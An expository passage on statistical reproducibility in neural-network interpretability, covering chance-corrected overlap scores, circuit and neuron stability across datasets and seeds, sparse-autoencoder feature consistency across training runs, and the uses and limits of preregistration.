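Suppose two runs each select 100 of 10,000 units at random. Each unit on the second list has a 1% chance of being on the first, so the lists share one unit on average. If each run selects 5,000 units, the lists share 2,500 on average. A 50% overlap between short lists is therefore strong evidence of agreement, but the same overlap is no evidence when each list covers half the layer.

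A chance-corrected score takes this into account. For two lists of k units out of N, with s units in common, it is

(s − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The chance-corrected overlap score averages 0 for random lists and is 1 for identical ones. With 10,000 units in total, two lists of 100 that share 40 units score 39/99, or 0.39, while two lists of 5,000 that share 2,600 score only 0.04. For lists of equal length, this score equals Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters. Studies of networks more often use the Jaccard index, which does not correct for chance. It divides the number of shared units by the number on at least one list, which gives 40/160, or 0.25, for the two lists of 100.

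Two runs of a test will usually produce different lists of units, even if neither list contains a false positive. Suppose 200 units respond to sentiment and the test has 50% power and no false positives. Each run finds about 100 of them, and a unit found in the first run has a 50% chance of being found in the second. The lists therefore share about 50 of the 150 units found in total, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. If all the units respond equally strongly, a Jaccard index of 0.8 requires 89% power.

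Comparing neurons' scores across datasets is more informative than comparing lists of the top neurons. In an earlier example, the true correlations in a layer of 4,096 neurons had a standard deviation of 0.02. If two teams each measured this layer on their own 2,000 reviews, their scores for the same neurons would have a correlation of about 0.44, because sampling noise is about as large as the true differences. Their lists of the 41 highest-scoring neurons would share only about four. With 100,000 reviews each, the lists would share about 32.

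### New inputs of the same kind

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much findings about circuits change with the sample of inputs. A circuit is a small set of connections that is supposed to carry out a task. They studied circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks: identifying who receives something in a short story, making a verb agree with its noun, and naming a year later than a given one.

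For each model and task, one study repeated the search for a circuit on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original inputs. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

New datasets gave more agreement than resampling, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The gap must have another cause, such as the new datasets being larger or more uniform. The average for paraphrases also leaves out the verb task, for which the researchers wrote no paraphrases.

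Méloux and colleagues attribute the instability to variation in the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a widely used approximation, the standard deviation exceeded the mean. Averaging over enough inputs can still give a reliable score. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the mean over 100 independent inputs is ten standard errors from zero. The selection step is a more likely source of the instability, because small changes in score can change which connections near the cut-off are kept.

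The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This check is reasonable and requires only computation, but a circuit with many weak connections could fail it even if every connection is real.

### The same neuron on another dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about relying on one dataset. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT. For each randomly chosen neuron in the final layer, they looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

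Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, though the published counts cover only 25 sets of the sentences that most activated a neuron. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. They also saw one in 82% of sets for random directions in the layer, which mix all the neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences therefore isn't evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than any other direction.

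A second analysis covered every neuron in the layer. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in each single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets.

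Despite the drop, most of the trends in one dataset were real associations in that dataset. They were far too common for most to be false positives, and a correction would have kept many of them. The researchers found that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so moving along a neuron's axis leads to different kinds of sentences in each.

The remaining 1.9% also matters. If the trends in the four datasets were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would show a trend in the same direction in all four, but 1.6% did, about 25 times as many. Some neurons have associations that hold across all four datasets, but nobody could have identified them from one dataset.

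### Matching units across training runs

The numbering of a hidden layer's neurons is arbitrary. If a researcher swapped the starting weights of neurons 12 and 1,207 and repeated the training exactly, she would get the same network with those two neurons swapped. Two networks may also divide the same information among their neurons differently, in which case some neurons in one have no counterpart in the other.

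To match the units of two networks, a researcher first calculates the similarity of every pair of units, one from each network, for example as the correlation of their activations on the same texts. For two autoencoders trained on the same layer, she can use the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Best-fit matching pairs each unit in the first network with its most similar unit in the second, even if another unit has the same match. One-to-one matching uses each unit only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose neuron A correlates at 0.9 with neuron X and 0.3 with Y, and neuron B correlates at 0.8 with X and 0.6 with Y. Best-fit matching pairs both A and B with X, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with Y, for an average of 0.75.

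Both methods search for agreement, so they can find it where there is none. When a neuron is matched to the best of 10,000 neurons in an unrelated network, the match's score is as inflated as that of the best of 10,000 unrelated neurons in the earlier sentiment example. One-to-one matching hardly helps, since there are still thousands of candidates. The remedy is again to measure the chosen matches on new texts.

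Some spurious matches between neurons persist on held-out texts. Two language models may represent similar information across a whole layer even if their individual neurons don't correspond. An arbitrary mixture of one model's neurons will then correlate with some neuron in the other, even on new texts. To test whether single neurons correspond, the researcher has to compare the real neurons' correlations with those of randomly rotated ones.

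### How many neurons recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best match in each of the other four models. They averaged the correlations with these four matches and subtracted the average that the neuron reached with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

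About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium passed (1,253 of 98,304), as did 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the cut-off, and 0.5 is strict. A neuron with an average correlation of 0.8 would fail if random mixtures reached 0.35, because the difference is only 0.45. The test therefore counts only very similar neurons, and some of the 95% to 99% that failed may still have counterparts. Neurons that matched well in one model usually matched well in the others, and many had simple roles, such as responding to a particular letter or to a comma just before the current token.

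*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single units correspond across models on average, without a cut-off. It compared Pythia-160M with 11 other language models and with a copy of itself trained from another seed. Best-fit matches between units were chosen on some of 627 sentences, and their correlations were measured on others. The average correlation was 0.27 for the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was positive for all 12 pairs, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.027.

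Arbitrary mixtures of units score nearly as high, so almost all of the 0.27 comes from similarity between whole layers. Without the rotated comparison, a reader could have taken 0.27 as the degree to which individual units recur. The copy with a different seed reached 0.30, only slightly more than the other models. A rotation chosen to give the best alignment scored much higher than the models' own units.

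De Varda and colleagues conclude that the units are neither arbitrary nor fully shared. This is compatible with the finding that 1% to 4% of neurons are universal, because a few units with close counterparts could produce a small average advantage. The studies also tested different units. Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons that each pass through a nonlinear function, which gives single neurons a special status, while De Varda and colleagues tested units of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

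### Autoencoder features across seeds

Retraining an autoencoder takes far less work than retraining the network, so there is more evidence on whether features repeat. Ideally, independent trainings on unlimited data would yield approximately the same features, apart from their order and sign. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such features identifiable.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched features one-to-one between the autoencoders, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared,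 compared with 30% in larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B.

In a typical one of nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other autoencoders, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Features therefore differ greatly in how often they recur. The unshared features often had accurate explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may still be absent from another autoencoder.

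Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another training run. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average is higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found, but they also required the encoder weights to match and used larger autoencoders, which share fewer features across runs.

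Best-fit matching doesn't explain this agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched features stayed nearly the same, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. They also trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, although automatically generated explanations could still score well. Checking stability can therefore reveal a problem that was not apparent from the interpretability scores in Heap and colleagues' study.

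The unstable features were not simply noise, because as a group they covered much the same directions across seeds. They fired less often than stable ones and responded more to punctuation and word fragments. Two autoencoders may represent the same plane in activation space using different directions within it. The researchers reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. This shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it holds for every unstable feature.

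A claim about a group of features may therefore be repeatable even if a list of single features is not. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks trained to solve physical equations. Matched features had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across autoencoder seeds, but the measured localisation of causal effects was stable across network seeds.

More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that matchings by encoder and decoder will agree as the data grow, but the proof assumes that every run approaches the same underlying features, which these results call into question.

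The design of the autoencoder makes a larger difference. In the GPT-2 study, an older type that penalises total activity had almost no unstable features, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main type. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, and report that the features were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six autoencoder designs. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should measure this consistency routinely. But consistency isn't enough, because a method can make the same mistake in every run.

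Features with similar directions can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the output when removed. In DINOv2, an image network, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. One-to-one matching works poorly when one run splits a feature that another keeps whole. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) addresses this by allowing one feature's activity to be divided among several in the other autoencoder.

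### Another analyst's choices

Psychologists and brain-imaging researchers have given the same data to many independent teams and compared their answers. No published study is known to have done this with a neural network. The nearest substitute is comparing methods, which can show how much the results depend on choices that different teams might make.

Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of their circuit search on the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying how they estimated each connection's effect, averaged it over inputs, and replaced its activations. On the task of naming a later year, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model equally often, on about 20% of inputs. But these six contained between 10 and 28 connections, and the smallest shared only three with the largest. The Jaccard index for that pair was 0.086. Their sizes would have allowed an index of up to 0.36,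 so the difference in size explains only part of the low overlap.

On the story task, one circuit shared only one connection with the most typical circuit. But all seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so the circuits that disagreed were all poor descriptions of the model. On the verb task, every circuit had a Jaccard index of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit. How much the analyst's choices matter therefore depends on the task.

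*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of ranking neurons by their association with a part of speech. It used the top 10, 30 and 50 of the 768 neurons in each of three BERT layers. Each method's average Jaccard index with the others ranged from 0.086 to 0.269, compared with 0.021 for random lists. Two lists of 50 with an index in that range would share between 8 and 21 neurons, compared with about three by chance.

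Fan and colleagues propose trusting the neurons that several methods select. This is sensible if the methods are likely to make different mistakes, but three of their six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalty, so they will tend to agree even when they are wrong.

The layers may still contain the information despite the disagreement. In BERT, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons that four of the methods selected. When so many neurons carry the information, analysts can agree that a layer encodes parts of speech and still publish very different lists of neurons.

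People's judgement varies too. In the BERT study with four datasets, the number of patterns the six annotators found ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 per neuron or direction. A second reader is therefore as important as a second dataset when a finding depends on someone reading the top sentences.

### Conditions for a repeatable result

These causes of failure suggest three conditions for findings to repeat. The researcher has to fix the family of tests and the cut-off before she sees the results. She needs enough independent inputs for high power, or her list will change from sample to sample even if every entry is right. She also has to publish the scores of all units, because other teams can't tell from a list alone whether a missing neuron just missed the cut-off or had no association.

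| Condition | Evidence from networks | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Declared family and cut-off | Lists change with the method and settings | The error guarantees are mathematical, and the experience with undeclared choices comes from other sciences |
| Enough independent inputs | Circuits change when researchers resample the inputs | The power calculations are general statistics |
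| Scores released for all units | No study has measured the benefit | The argument is statistical |
| Held-out confirmation, including other kinds of text | BERT neurons change their apparent concept between datasets | Brain imaging supplies most of the evidence on selection and measurement with the same data |
| Several seeds | Strong for autoencoder features, with some evidence for neurons | Little |
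| Analysis variants reported together | Circuits and neuron rankings differ between methods | The experience that full reporting improves reliability comes from other sciences |

The evidence from neural networks mostly shows that a problem exists. Researchers have measured how much features vary between seeds, but they haven't tested whether papers that meet all six conditions hold up better than papers that don't.

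The conditions under which a finding must repeat depend on the claim. A researcher who wants to monitor one model with one feature doesn't need a second training seed, because she will never use the feature from another training run. If she claims that language models in general develop a sentiment feature, she needs to test other architectures and training data as well as several seeds.

The number of seeds limits how strong a claim about one feature can be. If a feature reappears in five out of five further runs, its true chance of reappearing is above 55% with 95% confidence. After ten out of ten, the bound is 74%, and reaching 95% takes 59 runs. This is feasible for autoencoders on a small model. Outside researchers cannot retrain the largest commercial models even once, so they can vary only the inputs, the autoencoder and the analysis.

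A researcher who tries several analyses should report them together. If a neuron passes under every combination of summary and score, the result depends less on her choices than if it passes under only two. But the analyses have to be reasonable, because adding a score that can't detect the association would make every neuron's result look fragile.

### Preregistration and its cost

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results, including the hypotheses, the family of tests, the cut-off and the analysis. It is standard for clinical trials and common in psychology. Readers can then distinguish a planned test from the best of many attempts. A dated note naming the task would have answered the reader who suspected p-hacking in the work on the GPT-2 neuron that predicts "an".

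A preregistered plan is less convincing for a network than for a clinical trial. Patients' outcomes don't exist yet when doctors register a trial, but a researcher using a public network and a public dataset could run the whole analysis in an afternoon and then write a plan to fit the result. To rule this out, the plan has to concern something she could not have tested, such as texts written after registration, an unreleased model, or labels that another team keeps secret until she has submitted her list.

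Writing an analysis plan in advance takes little time, but a researcher has to make decisions before she knows much about the network. If she commits to testing each neuron's average activation and the sentiment neurons turn out to respond only at the last token, her planned test will miss them. She can still report an analysis of last-token activations, but only as exploratory, and she needs new data to confirm it.

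She can reduce this drawback by registering after a first round of exploration. For example, she could explore a fifth of her reviews, register 50 neurons, one score and a threshold of 0.05/50, and only then open the remaining reviews. This adds a dated record to the usual split between selection and confirmation.

Preregistration protects against undeclared choices, but not against narrow data or an unstable feature. A preregistered test of neuron 221 on Quora questions could have passed even though the finding does not hold on Wikipedia. Preregistration adds little to a scan that only produces candidates. It is worth the effort when someone will act on the result, for instance by removing the selected neurons from a model that people use.
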